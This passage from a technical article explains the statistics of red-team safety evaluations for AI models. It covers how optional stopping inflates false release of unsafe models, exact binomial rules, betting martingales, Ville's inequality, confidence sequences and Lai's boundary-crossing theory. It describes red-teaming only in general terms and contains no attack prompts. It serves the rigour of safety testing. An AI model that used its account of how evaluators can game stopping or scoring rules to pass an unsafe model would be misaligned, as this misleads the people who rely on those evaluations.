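# Anytime confidence bounds for red-team safety evaluations: what Lai's boundary-crossing theory says about false release decisions

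## False release and the problem of looking early

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to see what harm an attacker could cause with it. People or programs write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, such as weapon-making instructions or fake news. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then marks each answer as harmful or not. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some lasted thirty minutes and some two weeks. Some stopped after a fixed number of queries, while others continued until the results met a convergence criterion, so when testing ended depended on the results.

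Developers cite this kind of evidence when they release a model. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the model's safety document), Anthropic reported high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported internal and external red-teaming of the safeguards against cyber misuse. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (in *AI Act Documents*) commits its signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to put a model on the market.

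A team that watches results arrive and stops once they look good enough may stop on a lucky streak and release an unsafe model. The statistician Tze Leung Lai published theorems in 1976 and 1988 that limit this kind of risk.

### Which error to control

A trial is one prompt or conversation, together with its scored answer. The *harm rate*, p, is the probability that one trial, drawn in a stated way, yields a harmful output. The method must be stated because, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the same model can show a different harm rate under another elicitation method, scoring rule, threat model or sampling protocol. Red teams usually publish an attack success rate, which Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, define as the proportion of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. The harm rate is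 the unknown probability underlying this observed proportion.

The model counts as unsafe if its harm rate is at or above the *tolerance*, p0. A tolerance of 1% makes the arithmetic easy, but it would be far too lax for harms such as giving working instructions for a nerve agent. A *false release* happens when a team declares that the harm rate is below p0 when it is actually at or above p0. The team also picks α, the largest probability of a false release that it will accept, usually 5%.

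A hypothesis test treats its two possible errors unequally. It rejects the null hypothesis only when the data would be rare if the null were true, so it rejects a true null with probability at most α. To keep the probability of false release at or below α, the null must be that the model is unsafe (p ≥ p0), and rejecting it must mean releasing the model.

If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is safe, as in a presumption of innocence, α limits how often the test blocks a safe model, but nothing limits how often it passes an unsafe one. A team can then improve its chance of release by testing less. Suppose it runs 20 trials on a model whose harm rate is exactly 1%, the tolerance. With probability 0.99^20, or 82%, it sees no harmful output, cannot reject the null, and releases the model. A model at five times the tolerance still passes 36% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues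 (2026) report in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners often assemble only 10 to 50 test cases.

Medical statisticians have long treated failing to find an effect as a much weaker result than showing that the effect is too small to matter. To show the latter, they use an equivalence test, whose null is that the effect is at least as large as a margin chosen beforehand, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) explains. Zhou and colleagues apply the distinction to AI audits with two opposed nulls. The "model's null" is that the system meets a target score on every sizeable group of inputs. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group on which the system falls below that score. Rejecting the model's null shows a fault, but failing to reject it does not certify the system. Rejecting the auditor's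 null means that the system has passed this particular audit, which is evidence about the system as a whole only if the auditor was good enough to find any failure that exists.

### A fixed number of trials

Suppose the trials are independent, each with the same harm rate, and the team fixes their number n before it starts. The simplest rule is to release only if no output is harmful. A model with harm rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises, so among unsafe models the one sitting exactly at the tolerance is the likeliest to slip through. At 1% the requirement is

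0.99^n ≤ 0.05.

With 298 trials the left side is 0.05004, which is just too large, and with 299 it is 0.0495. So 299 clean trials are enough. Kaur gives the same number for keeping what she calls false certification below 5%.

The rule extends to runs with a few harmful outputs. If the team sees k of them in n trials, it asks how likely k or fewer would have been at the tolerance, and releases if

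Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p0^i · (1 − p0)^(n − i) ≤ α,

where C(n, i) counts the ways of placing i harmful outputs among n trials. This is the exact binomial rule, or Clopper–Pearson rule. It amounts to computing the upper limit of a one-sided confidence interval for the harm rate and checking it against the tolerance. After 520 clean trials, for example, the 95% upper limit is 0.57%, as Kaur calculates (the shortcut "three divided by n" gives nearly the same). With one harmful output allowed, the rule needs 473 trials at a tolerance of 1%. With two it needs 628, and with three 773.

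All of this is correct, but the test often fails safe models. A model with a harm rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, completes 299 trials without a harmful output only 22% of the time. Even a model with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the tolerance, fails about one time in four. Planning for 773 trials and allowing up to three harmful outputs helps, but the model at 0.5% still passes only 46% of the time.

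A team that planned 299 trials and sees one harmful output has a legitimate reason to keep testing, since the model may be fine and the sample unlucky. It may also have a worse reason, which is to avoid having to revise the model. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, found that red-teaming often comes late in development and occasionally just before public release, when any finding may force a costly iteration.

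### The cost of a second look

A *stopping rule* determines after each trial, from the results so far, whether to stop testing. One such rule is to stop after 299 trials regardless of the results. The team that keeps going follows a different rule. It releases at trial 299 if it has seen no harmful outputs. Otherwise it continues to trial 473 and releases if it has seen at most one, then to trial 628 with at most two allowed, and so on. Each of these checks would have been a valid 5% test if the team had planned only that check.

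Take a model at exactly 1%, so that any release is a false one. The team releases it at the first look with probability 0.0495. For the second look, consider what has to happen for the team to release at trial 473 and not before:

- The first 299 trials contain at least one harmful output, or the team would already have stopped.
- All 473 trials together contain at most one.

Both conditions hold only if there is exactly one harmful output, it falls somewhere in the first 299 trials, and the next 174 trials are clean. The harmful output has 299 possible places. Every such sequence has one harmful and 472 harmless trials, so each has probability 0.01 × 0.99^472, about 0.0000871. Multiplying,

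299 × 0.01 × 0.99^472 = 0.0260.

The probability of a false release by the second look is therefore 0.0495 + 0.0260 = 0.0756, or 7.6%.

The combined false release rate is less than 5% plus 5% because the two checks overlap. Nearly half of the runs that satisfy the rule at 473 trials were also clean at 299, and they count only once. The early look adds false releases from runs that were clean at 299 but would have shown two or more harmful outputs by 473. These make up 2.6% of all runs, and a team committed to 473 trials would have caught them.

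A false release at the third look requires exactly two harmful outputs in the first 473 trials, at least one of them in the first 299, followed by 155 clean trials. There are 96,577 such arrangements, each with probability 0.01² × 0.99^626, so the third look adds 1.8 percentage points to the probability of a false release.

| Look at trial | Harmful outputs allowed | Chance of first release here | Chance of false release so far |
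|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 4.95% | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 2.60% | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 1.79% | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 1.38% | 10.7% |

By the fourth look, the real error rate is more than double the advertised one. Checking after every trial up to 773 doesn't raise it further. The count of harmful outputs never falls, and the number allowed rises only at the four points in the table, so a release can newly become possible only at those points.

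Klim McPherson warned doctors in 1974 that testing accumulating trial data ten times without adjustment raises a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that each look would need a threshold of 1.07% to bring the total back to 5% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Patra and Jha simulated 20,000 two-group studies with no true effect and 100 looks each, and the naive rule gave a false positive in 37.6% of them. The error grows more slowly with yes-or-no (binomial) data. A table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* puts the actual error rate after 100 pairs of observations at 22.7% for binomial data and 37.4% for continuous data. After ten pairs, the binomial figure is only 5.5%.

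### Looking without limit

If the team can keep testing without limit, the probability of a false release rises to 1. Robbins (1952) made this argument in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, using the example of an unscrupulous experimenter who keeps sampling until an ordinary significance test gives the desired result. The argument rests on the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far random sums stray from their average.

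For the red team, let X_n be the number of harmful outputs after n trials at a harm rate of exactly p0. Measure the shortfall below the expected number in standard deviations:

Z_n = (n·p0 − X_n) / √(n·p0·(1 − p0)).

For large n, the 5% rule permits release roughly when Z_n exceeds 1.645. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that, with probability 1, Z_n keeps returning to values close to √(2 ln ln n), which grows without limit. Z_n will therefore eventually exceed 1.645, or any other constant, so a team that keeps testing is certain to be allowed to release eventually. A smaller α delays this but does not prevent it.

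Suppose the team looks at its results only each time the sample has grown a hundredfold. At each look, 99% of the trials are new, so the result hardly depends on earlier looks, and the team has a nearly independent 5% chance of a false release. The probability of avoiding a false release at all k looks is about 0.95^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

The same picture shows how slow the process is. The statistician I. J. Good thought it too slow to matter. In a comment that Science 2.0 reproduces, he said one would have to sample for billions of years to be reasonably sure of a deviation of three standard deviations. This is a fair point for strict thresholds, because √(2 ln ln n) does not reach 3 until n is around 10^39. But at a 5% threshold, the error had doubled within 773 trials. The practical problem starts at the second look, long before the certainty in the infinite limit that concerns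 theorists.

A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood of the data, so the reason for stopping an evaluation is irrelevant to it. Pilditch (2026) invokes this stopping rule principle in *Knowing When to Stop*, which presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. The principle does not bound how often a policy releases unsafe models, so looking early can still matter in a Bayesian evaluation. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) recounts a simulation with a fair coin and up to 1,500 flips per sequence, in which stopping on a Bayes factor (a ratio of how well two hypotheses predicted the data) led to a false rejection in just over 20% of sequences. That is lower than the error rate of repeated significance testing, which approaches 100%, but still well above 5%.

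Robbins suggested fixing the sample size in advance or, since that is often too rigid, setting lower and upper limits on it and calculating the error for that range. He also noted that nobody has to be cheating, because the experimenter and the statistician "are often the same person". A more flexible solution is to use a stricter threshold that holds at every sample size simultaneously.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

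People call red-teaming adaptive for three different reasons. The team may use the results to decide when to stop, use them to choose which inputs to try next, or change the model, scorer or threshold partway through. An argument that justifies early stopping doesn't cover the other two cases, which each need a separate argument.

Stopping is the mildest case because the inputs still come from the same source, the model and the judge don't change, and p is the same at trial 700 as at trial 1. Only the length of the run depends on chance, so counting paths was enough to find the error.

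Choosing each input in light of earlier results changes the probability of a harmful output. In Robbins's two-coin example, a player keeps tossing the same coin after heads and switches after tails. Here heads stands for a harmful output, and the coins stand for two families of prompts, one that never works and one that works half the time. An attacker who alternates between them succeeds on 25% of attempts, while one who follows the stay-or-switch rule succeeds, in the long run, on 33%. The model is the same in both cases, so neither figure alone is its harm rate. Kaur concludes that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the one before, has run only one trial, and that only a new campaign from a fresh start counts as a second.

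Changing the model under test is the easiest mistake to overlook, because it looks like diligence. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that organizations put mitigations in place and then verify that they have not introduced new problems. But the clean trials from before a fix were run on a different version of the model. Restarting the count after each fix is better, but it does not remove the risk of a false release. If the fixes accomplish nothing and the harm rate stays at 1%, a team that runs 299 new trials after each fix has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean set in ten attempts.

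The scoring rule can also change. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same judgments of the same outputs, scored from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only the top score. A team that chooses its cutoff after seeing both rates is choosing its result. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured how similar freedom affects false positives in a related setting. Language models analysed experiments with no real effect and could revise their method of analysis over ten rounds. When they saw the complete data throughout, they reported an effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model, against a target of 5%. When they had to fix each round's method before seeing that round's data, the range fell to 5.4% to 7.9%.

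## Evidence bounds that hold at every sample size

A betting argument gives a threshold that remains valid however many times evaluators check the results. Suppose a bettor thinks the model is safe, and a bookmaker sets the odds as if its harm rate were exactly at the tolerance. If the true harm rate is at or above the tolerance, the bettor can't expect to profit, however long the game lasts and whenever the bettor stops. A bettor who turns 1 dollar into 20 therefore has strong evidence that the harm rate is below the tolerance. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023) build a general theory of testing on this idea in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. For now, assume that the trials are independent and share one harm rate, p.

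### A bet against "unsafe"

The evidence starts at 1. Before testing, the team picks a rate q below the tolerance p0, as a guess at how safe the model is. After each trial it multiplies the evidence by

(1 − q)/(1 − p0) if the output was harmless, or

q/p0 if the output was harmful.

The factor for a harmless output is above 1 and the factor for a harmful one is below 1. With p0 = 1% and q = 0.5%, a harmless output raises the evidence by about half a percent (0.995/0.99 = 1.00505), and a harmful output cuts it in half. After n trials with X_n harmful outputs, the evidence is

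M_n = (q/p0)^X_n × ((1 − q)/(1 − p0))^(n − X_n).

This likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed results at a harm rate of q divided by their probability at p0.

To see what an unsafe model does to the evidence, take the average factor per trial at a true harm rate of p:

f(p) = (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p0) + p × q/p0.

At p = p0, f(p) = (1 − q) + q = 1. The function is linear in p, with slope q/p0 − (1 − q)/(1 − p0), which is negative because q/p0 is below 1 and (1 − q)/(1 − p0) is above 1. So f(p) is at most 1 for every p at or above p0. In the example, the average factor is 1.0025 at a harm rate of 0.5%, 1 at 1%, and 0.995 at 2%.

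A *test martingale* is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, is never negative, and has no expected growth if the hypothesis being tested is true. (Strictly, M_n is a martingale only at p0. At higher harm rates its expected value falls, which makes it a supermartingale.) The hypothesis here is "the model is unsafe", which covers every harm rate from 1% to 100%. The same bet works for all of these rates, so the team doesn't need to know how unsafe the model might be.

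### Ville's inequality

Having no expected growth doesn't keep the evidence low in every run. A lucky streak can still push it up. Ville's inequality limits how often this happens. If M_n is a test martingale and the hypothesis is true, then

P(M_n ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

The inequality includes the words "for some n", which the fixed-sample rule lacked, so it covers the whole run, including every point when the team might have looked at the data.

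The proof is short. Suppose the team freezes the evidence the moment it reaches 1/α. Freezing amounts to multiplying by 1 from then on, so the expected value after N trials is still at most 1. Runs that have frozen by trial N each hold at least 1/α, and all other runs hold at least 0. Therefore

(1/α) × P(frozen by trial N) ≤ 1,

and the probability of freezing by trial N is at most α. Nothing in the argument depends on N, so the bound also holds with no limit on the number of trials.

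The resulting rule is to release only if the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% chance of false release. The team can check after every trial, stop whenever it likes, and extend a test past its planned end.

*Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (Pace and Salvan, 2020) reproduces another proof by Robbins, which resembles the path counting that showed the effect of a second look. The proof considers every sequence of results that ends at the trial where the evidence first reaches 20. Each sequence is at least 20 times as probable at harm rate q as at p0, because the evidence is the ratio of those two probabilities. No two of these sequences can happen in the same run, so their probabilities at q add up to at most 1, and their probabilities at p0 add up to at most 1/20. The freezing argument also covers harm rates above p0.

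An inequality can be true and still wasteful. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, work out exactly what the proof throws away. For a threshold b and a deadline of N trials,

1 = b × P(crossing by N) + V + D + R.

V is the expected overshoot, the amount by which the evidence exceeds the threshold when it crosses. D is the sum of the expected losses before crossing, and R is the expected evidence in runs that haven't crossed by the deadline. In one bet on a coin with a 90% chance of heads against a fair coin, with a threshold of 20, overshoot alone made up 30% of the total. The true error rate over 50 tosses was 3.5% instead of 5%.

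When harms are rare, the evidence barely overshoots the threshold. With q = 0.5%, it rises by half a percent at a time, so it can't pass 20 by more than about 0.1. If the harm rate is exactly 1% and the team sets no limit on testing, the identity gives a false release probability between 4.97% and 5%. Ville's inequality is therefore nearly exact here, and a team with no deadline would gain almost nothing from a more refined threshold.

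A team that commits to a maximum sample size can use a lower evidence threshold. De la Peña and colleagues tested whether a coin was fair by betting that it landed heads 60% of the time, with at most 150 tosses. Because they committed to that limit, they could lower the threshold from 20 to 13.2, which raised the chance of detecting the biased coin from 64% to 71%. The guarantee no longer holds if testing continues past the limit.

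### Choosing the bet

Any q below p0 keeps the probability of false release at or below α, but the choice of q affects how long it takes to release a safe model.

The most extreme choice is q = 0. Each harmless output then multiplies the evidence by 1/0.99, which gives the fixed-sample rule of 299 clean trials again. But a single harmful output multiplies the evidence by zero, and it stays at zero whatever the later results. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". This is why the team in the earlier example could not properly continue to trial 473 after seeing one harmful output.

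With q = 0.5%, release requires 595 trials with no harmful outputs, since 1.00505^594 is 19.9 and 1.00505^595 is just over 20. In exchange, a harmful output halves the evidence instead of eliminating it, and about 138 harmless outputs double it again (ln 2 / ln 1.00505 = 137.6). With one harmful output, release happens at trial 734.

Instead of settling on one q, the team can divide its starting stake among many values and add up the winnings. This is a *mixture*. If none of the separate bets has expected growth, neither does their sum, so Ville's inequality still applies. Spreading the stake evenly over all q from 0 to p0 gives

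M_n = (1/p0) × ∫ (q/p0)^X_n × ((1 − q)/(1 − p0))^(n − X_n) dq, with q running from 0 to p0.

For a clean run the integral works out to

M_n = [1 − (1 − p0)^(n+1)] / [p0 × (n + 1) × (1 − p0)^n].

At p0 = 1%, this is 19.88 after 448 clean trials and 20.04 after 449. Release therefore requires 449 trials if no output is harmful, or 683 if one is.

The table gives the number of trials needed for release at a 1% tolerance and an α of 5%. The second column repeats the fixed-sample figures for comparison.

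| Harmful outputs | One planned look | q = 0 | q = 0.1% | q = 0.5% | Even mixture, 0 to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299 | 332 | 595 | 449 |
| 1 | 473 | never | 587 | 734 | 683 |
| 2 | 628 | never | 842 | 872 | 882 |
| 3 | 773 | never | 1,098 | 1,011 | 1,065 |

In this table, q = 0.1% needs only 332 clean trials, and it needs fewer trials than the mixture even after one or two harmful outputs. But each harmful output cuts the evidence to a tenth, and it takes 254 harmless ones to recover. A model with a harm rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, produces a harmful output about every 200 trials, so it tends to lose evidence faster than it gains it. In many runs it would never pass. The harm rate at which gains and losses balance is 0.39% for q = 0.1% and 0.72% for q = 0.5%.

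The long-run speed of a bet is its average gain in the logarithm of the evidence per trial. Ramdas and colleagues explain that, if the true harm rate were known, setting q equal to it would make this gain as large as possible. For a model at 0.5% and a bet at q = 0.5%, the gain is

0.995 × ln(0.995/0.99) + 0.005 × ln(0.5) = 0.00155.

The evidence must gain ln 20, or 3.0, so the test takes about 1,940 trials on average. This is far more than 595 because a model that produces harmful outputs 0.5% of the time will rarely get through 595 trials without one. With the same bet, a model at 0.1% takes about 690 trials. The clean-run figures in the table are therefore the best case for each bet, and a team that plans only that many trials will often run out before a safe model passes.

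The mixture is useful because the team rarely knows the true harm rate. Some of its stake is always on values of q close to the true rate, and these bets eventually make up most of the total. For any harm rate below 1%, the mixture's evidence will eventually reach 20 with probability 1. Harmful outputs add fewer trials to the wait as they accumulate. The first adds 234 and the third adds 183, because the early losses fall mostly on the bets with very low q, which lose the most when a harmful output occurs.

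When the true rate equals the tolerance, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that Z_n (the shortfall in standard deviations) eventually crosses any constant threshold. The mixture also avoids this problem, because its evidence threshold of 20 corresponds to a threshold on Z_n that rises roughly like √(ln n), faster than the √(2 ln ln n) that limits Z_n.

The team must fix the weights before it sees any data, because moving the stake afterwards to whichever q did best would be like betting after the race. It may, however, use the results so far to choose a new q for each coming trial, and the average factor at p0 is still 1. If the team sets q to the proportion of harmful outputs so far, q will be zero after a start with no harmful outputs, and the next harmful output would wipe out the entire stake. The usual remedy is to move the estimate slightly away from zero.

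### Confidence sequences

Under the release rule, the team tests only whether the harm rate p is below the 1% tolerance. To get a range of plausible harm rates, the team can use the same results to run a separate bet against "p is at least θ" for every possible rate θ. At each sample size, it keeps the values of θ against which the evidence is still below 20.

The true harm rate is one of these candidates. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the evidence against it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. So with probability at least 95%, the true rate is never thrown out. The team runs infinitely many tests but needs no correction for multiple testing, because only the test of the true rate can cause a mistake.

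The resulting series of intervals, one per sample size, is a *confidence sequence*, which means that with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true value. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence* (2025) states equivalently that the interval at any stopping time contains the true value with at least that probability. An ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed this coverage only for a sample size fixed in advance.

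With a uniform mixture from 0 to θ in each test, 1,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 0.45%, compared with 0.30% for a fixed-sample limit. A team that uses the mixture limit can keep testing and publish a new limit every day without losing the 95% guarantee.

Robbins built a two-sided version. Spread weights over all possible harm rates, average the probability of the observed results with those weights, and keep every θ at which the results are at least α times as probable as this average. Pace and Salvan work this out for yes-or-no data. With even weights from 0 to 100%, the average probability of any given number of harmful outputs in n trials is simply 1/(n + 1). After a clean run, then, a harm rate of 1% drops out once

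0.99^n < 0.05/(n + 1),

which takes 984 trials. That is more than double the 449 needed by the mixture from 0 to 1%. Here 99% of the weight sits on harm rates above the tolerance, where it does nothing to help show that the model is safe. A team that cares about one tolerance should put its weights below it.

Pace and Salvan also simulated 10,000 runs of normally distributed data, checking the interval for the mean at every sample size from 10 to 4,000. Ordinary 95% intervals missed the true mean at some point in 54% of runs. Robbins's 95% sequence, with weights centred on the true mean and a spread equal to that of the data, missed it in 2.3%. When they centred the weights five standard deviations away, no run missed it, because badly centred weights make the intervals wider. The intervals are then less precise, but the guarantee still holds.

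Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Uniform, Nonparametric, Nonasymptotic Confidence Sequences*, found that one of their confidence sequences stays within twice the width of the ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. They also explain that a mixture of bets matters for estimation because a sequence built from a single bet is valid, but its width never shrinks to zero.

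### From Ville to Lai

Jean Ville introduced the test martingale in 1939 while studying betting strategies, and proved what is now called Ville's inequality. According to Ramdas and colleagues, he called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin because it implies that someone who starts with one coin and tries to win the casino's entire capital will probably fail.

Statisticians reached the same mathematics through work on tests that stop early. Abraham Wald worked on such tests during the Second World War for a research group at Columbia University that advised the US Department of Defense. His sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, tracks a likelihood ratio and stops when the ratio leaves a fixed range. *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985* (Lai, 2009) recounts that Wald developed his tools from scratch and that Joseph Doob later recognised the martingales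 in them.

Wald's test compares two specific values. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins wanted to test a whole range of values and to keep going for as long as necessary. In 1967 they worked with *exponential families*, classes of distributions, including the Bernoulli, Poisson and Gaussian, whose log-density is linear in a statistic of the data up to a normalizing term. For a sum S_n of n observations from such a family, they used the martingale

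exp(λ·S_n − n·ψ(λ)),

where ψ(λ) is the logarithm of the average of exp(λX) for a single observation X. The bet on the harm rate is a case of this. Setting λ = ln[q(1 − p0)/(p0(1 − q))] and counting harmful outputs turns the formula into M_n. Darling and Robbins divided the run into blocks, used a different λ in each, and added up the error probabilities. They also introduced the definition of a confidence sequence that statisticians use today, though *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence* traces the study of such sequences back to Edward Paulson as well.

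A year later, Robbins and his former student David Siegmund found a simpler construction, the mixture, which averages over λ instead of changing it from block to block. They showed that suitable weights give a boundary that rises only as fast as the law of the iterated logarithm requires. Robbins and Siegmund (1970), in *Boundary Crossing Probabilities for the Wiener Process and Sample Sums*, applied the method to the Wiener process, a continuous random path. Because the path has no jumps, it cannot overshoot the boundary, so they could calculate the crossing probability exactly instead of only bounding it. Robbins (1970), in *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*, presented the statistical side of the programme, drawing on lectures he had given the previous summer.

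Lai had arrived at Columbia as a graduate student in 1968 and heard about this work around the time of those lectures. He asked Siegmund to supervise him and wrote a thesis called *Confidence Sequences and Martingales*. Two papers followed in the spring of 1976.

*On Confidence Sequences* (Lai, March 1976) uses likelihood-ratio martingales to construct confidence sequences for the parameters of the binomial, Poisson, uniform, gamma and other distributions. A red team counting harmful outputs needs the binomial case. Lai also proved that for exponential families the intervals eventually shrink to the true parameter. Not every confidence sequence does this, as the single-bet sequences show. The condition, as Lai later summarised it, is that the weights give positive probability to every open interval of possible parameter values, so that there is always a bet close to the truth. The paper also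 covers nuisance parameters, which are unknown quantities that affect the data but aren't of interest themselves. Its main example is estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution whose variance is unknown, for which Lai obtained crossing probabilities for the sequence of Student's t-statistics.

*Boundary Crossing Probabilities for Sample Sums and Confidence Sequences* (Lai, 1976) considers the boundaries that Robbins and Siegmund had studied for the Wiener process. Real data arrive in separate observations, so Lai used martingales built from moment-generating functions (the average of exp(λX)) to obtain crossing probabilities for sums of independent observations. He then proved invariance theorems, which show that these probabilities approach the same limit for many different distributions of the observations. The paper applies these results to confidence sequences and to power-one tests,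 which continue sampling until they reject the hypothesis and are certain to reject it eventually if it is false. The release rule with the even mixture is a power-one test.

The coverage guarantee of the confidence sequences comes from a martingale inequality that holds from the first observation onward, whereas the invariance theorems concern a limit. The guarantee needs no normal approximation, which is a large advantage in red-teaming because such approximations are at their worst when harmful outputs are rare and the team has seen only zero or one of them. It does assume that the chosen family of distributions is correct, as the Bernoulli family must be for independent yes-or-no trials with a constant harm rate.

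Pace and Salvan describe confidence sequences as neglected after the technical papers of the 1970s, and Ramdas and colleagues date their revival to about 2017. Lai turned to moving boundaries for a different statistic and published theorems on them in 1988.

### E-processes

The revival brought a more general concept, the e-value, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis tested. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that yields an e-value at every stopping time. Ville's inequality holds for e-processes too, so the rule "release only if the evidence reaches 1/α" still applies unchanged.

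Every test martingale is an e-process, including the bet against "unsafe". The wider concept is useful when the hypothesis is so broad that no single bet can make money against all of it. An example is exchangeability, the hypothesis that the order of the observations carries no information. Ramdas and colleagues point out that, when a bettor sees all the data, no permitted bet against exchangeability can ever gain. A bettor can instead play a separate game against each distribution in the hypothesis and report the lowest wealth from any of them. This minimum never exceeds the wealth from any one game. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (2022) uses that property as an equivalent definition, requiring that, under each distribution, some martingale starting at 1 stays at or above the e-process.

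E-values are also easy to combine. The average of two e-values is an e-value, even if they come from the same data, and so is the product of two independent ones. Suppose one red team bets at q = 0.5% and stops after 299 clean trials, with evidence of 4.51. Another team makes the same bet on fresh trials and stops after 296 clean ones, with evidence of 4.44. Neither result could justify release alone, but their product is just over 20, the same as one team would have after 595 clean trials.

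Not every valid sequential method supplies evidence that can be multiplied in this way. Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance*, examined the sequence that Lai gave in 1976 for this problem, a theorem which he had stated almost without proof. The intervals are

sample mean ± s_n × √((bn)^(1/n) − 1),

where s_n is the sample standard deviation and b is a constant set in advance from α and the starting sample size, which must be at least 2. Wang and Ramdas filled in the missing steps and confirmed that the intervals are valid at all later sample sizes simultaneously. They also found that the construction yields no e-process.

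The cause is the choice of weights. Lai spread them evenly over every possible mean from minus infinity to plus infinity, so their total is infinite, and he used similarly unbounded weights for the standard deviation. The flat weights on the mean produce a martingale whose expected value is infinite from the start. An e-process needs an expected value of at most 1, and no rescaling can bring infinity down to 1. Ville's inequality in its usual form gives no useful bound here either. Wang and Ramdas rely on an extended version, which for a threshold b reads

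P(M_n ≥ b for some n) ≤ (1/b) × E[M_0, counted only where M_0 < b] + P(M_0 ≥ b).

Here M_0 is the value of the process at the start of monitoring. The right-hand side can be small even if the plain average of M_0 is infinite, because very large starting values affect it only through their probability. The bound limits how often the intervals miss, but it doesn't turn the process into evidence that a second team could multiply by its own. Replacing the flat weights on the mean with Gaussian ones fixes this, and Wang and Ramdas found that it also gives tighter intervals. Binary scoring avoids the problem because weights spread over harm rates between 0 and p0 can always add up to 1.

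## Lai's 1988 theorems on crossing a moving boundary

A bettor against "unsafe" must choose the rate q, or a spread of rates, before the trials begin. Statisticians often wait for the data instead, then find the harm rate that fits best and measure how much better it fits than the tolerance does. This statistic overstates the evidence, and Ville's inequality gives no threshold for it. In two 1988 papers, Lai compares it with a boundary that falls as the number of trials grows, and works out how often it crosses on the wrong side.

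### A likelihood ratio chosen in hindsight

Lai (1988), in *Boundary Crossing Problems for Sample Means*, considers independent observations from an exponential family, with density (relative to a fixed base measure)

exp(θx − ψ(θ)).

Here x is the observation, θ is the natural parameter, and ψ(θ) is the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mean of an observation is ψ′(θ), and its variance is ψ″(θ). The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable. In an exponential family, it is the θ for which ψ′(θ) equals the sample average.

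The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* I(θ, λ) measures how quickly data from θ build up evidence against λ. It is the average, when θ is true, of the log of the ratio between the probabilities of one observation under θ and under λ. For an exponential family this works out to

I(θ, λ) = (θ − λ)·ψ′(θ) − ψ(θ) + ψ(λ),

which is zero if θ = λ and positive otherwise.

With yes-or-no scoring, x is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The natural parameter is then the log-odds of harm, θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), and ψ(θ) = ln(1 + e^θ). The estimated harm rate is simply the observed proportion, p̂ = X_n/n. The divergence from the estimate to the tolerance is

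I(p̂, p0) = p̂·ln(p̂/p0) + (1 − p̂)·ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p0)).

If no output has been harmful, the first term is zero, and at a tolerance of 1% the divergence is ln(1/0.99), or 0.01005.

The *generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) statistic* is n·I(p̂, p0), where n is the number of trials. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the highest probability that any harm rate gives the data divided by their probability at the tolerance. For example, with 5 harmful outputs in 1,000 trials, the best-fitting rate is 0.5%, the statistic is 1.55, and the data are e^1.55 = 4.7 times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%. A bettor who happened to choose q = 0.5% in advance would have exactly this much evidence, and using the GLR statistic amounts to assuming such a lucky choice in every run.

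Near the tolerance, the GLR statistic is about half the square of Z_n, the shortfall in standard deviations. The ordinary 5% rule, Z_n above 1.645, therefore corresponds to a GLR threshold of about 1.35, which is too low for a team that checks its results repeatedly.

Lai's theorems also cover observations with several components, which would suit a team that scores several kinds of harm at once. A team that records a single yes-or-no score needs only the one-dimensional case.

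### Why the boundary falls

Lai was not trying to hold the chance of a false release at 5%. He started from a decision problem in which both mistakes and trials cost something. A wrong decision costs 1, whichever way it is wrong, and each trial costs c. The harm rate has a prior distribution π, and the aim is to make the average total cost, or Bayes risk, as small as possible:

risk = average probability of a wrong decision + c × average number of trials.

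If c is 1/10,000, then 10,000 trials cost as much as one wrong decision.

An exact solution exists, but statisticians have to compute its stopping region numerically. Lai's rule is much simpler. Stop at the first trial n at which

n·I(p̂, p0) ≥ g(cn),

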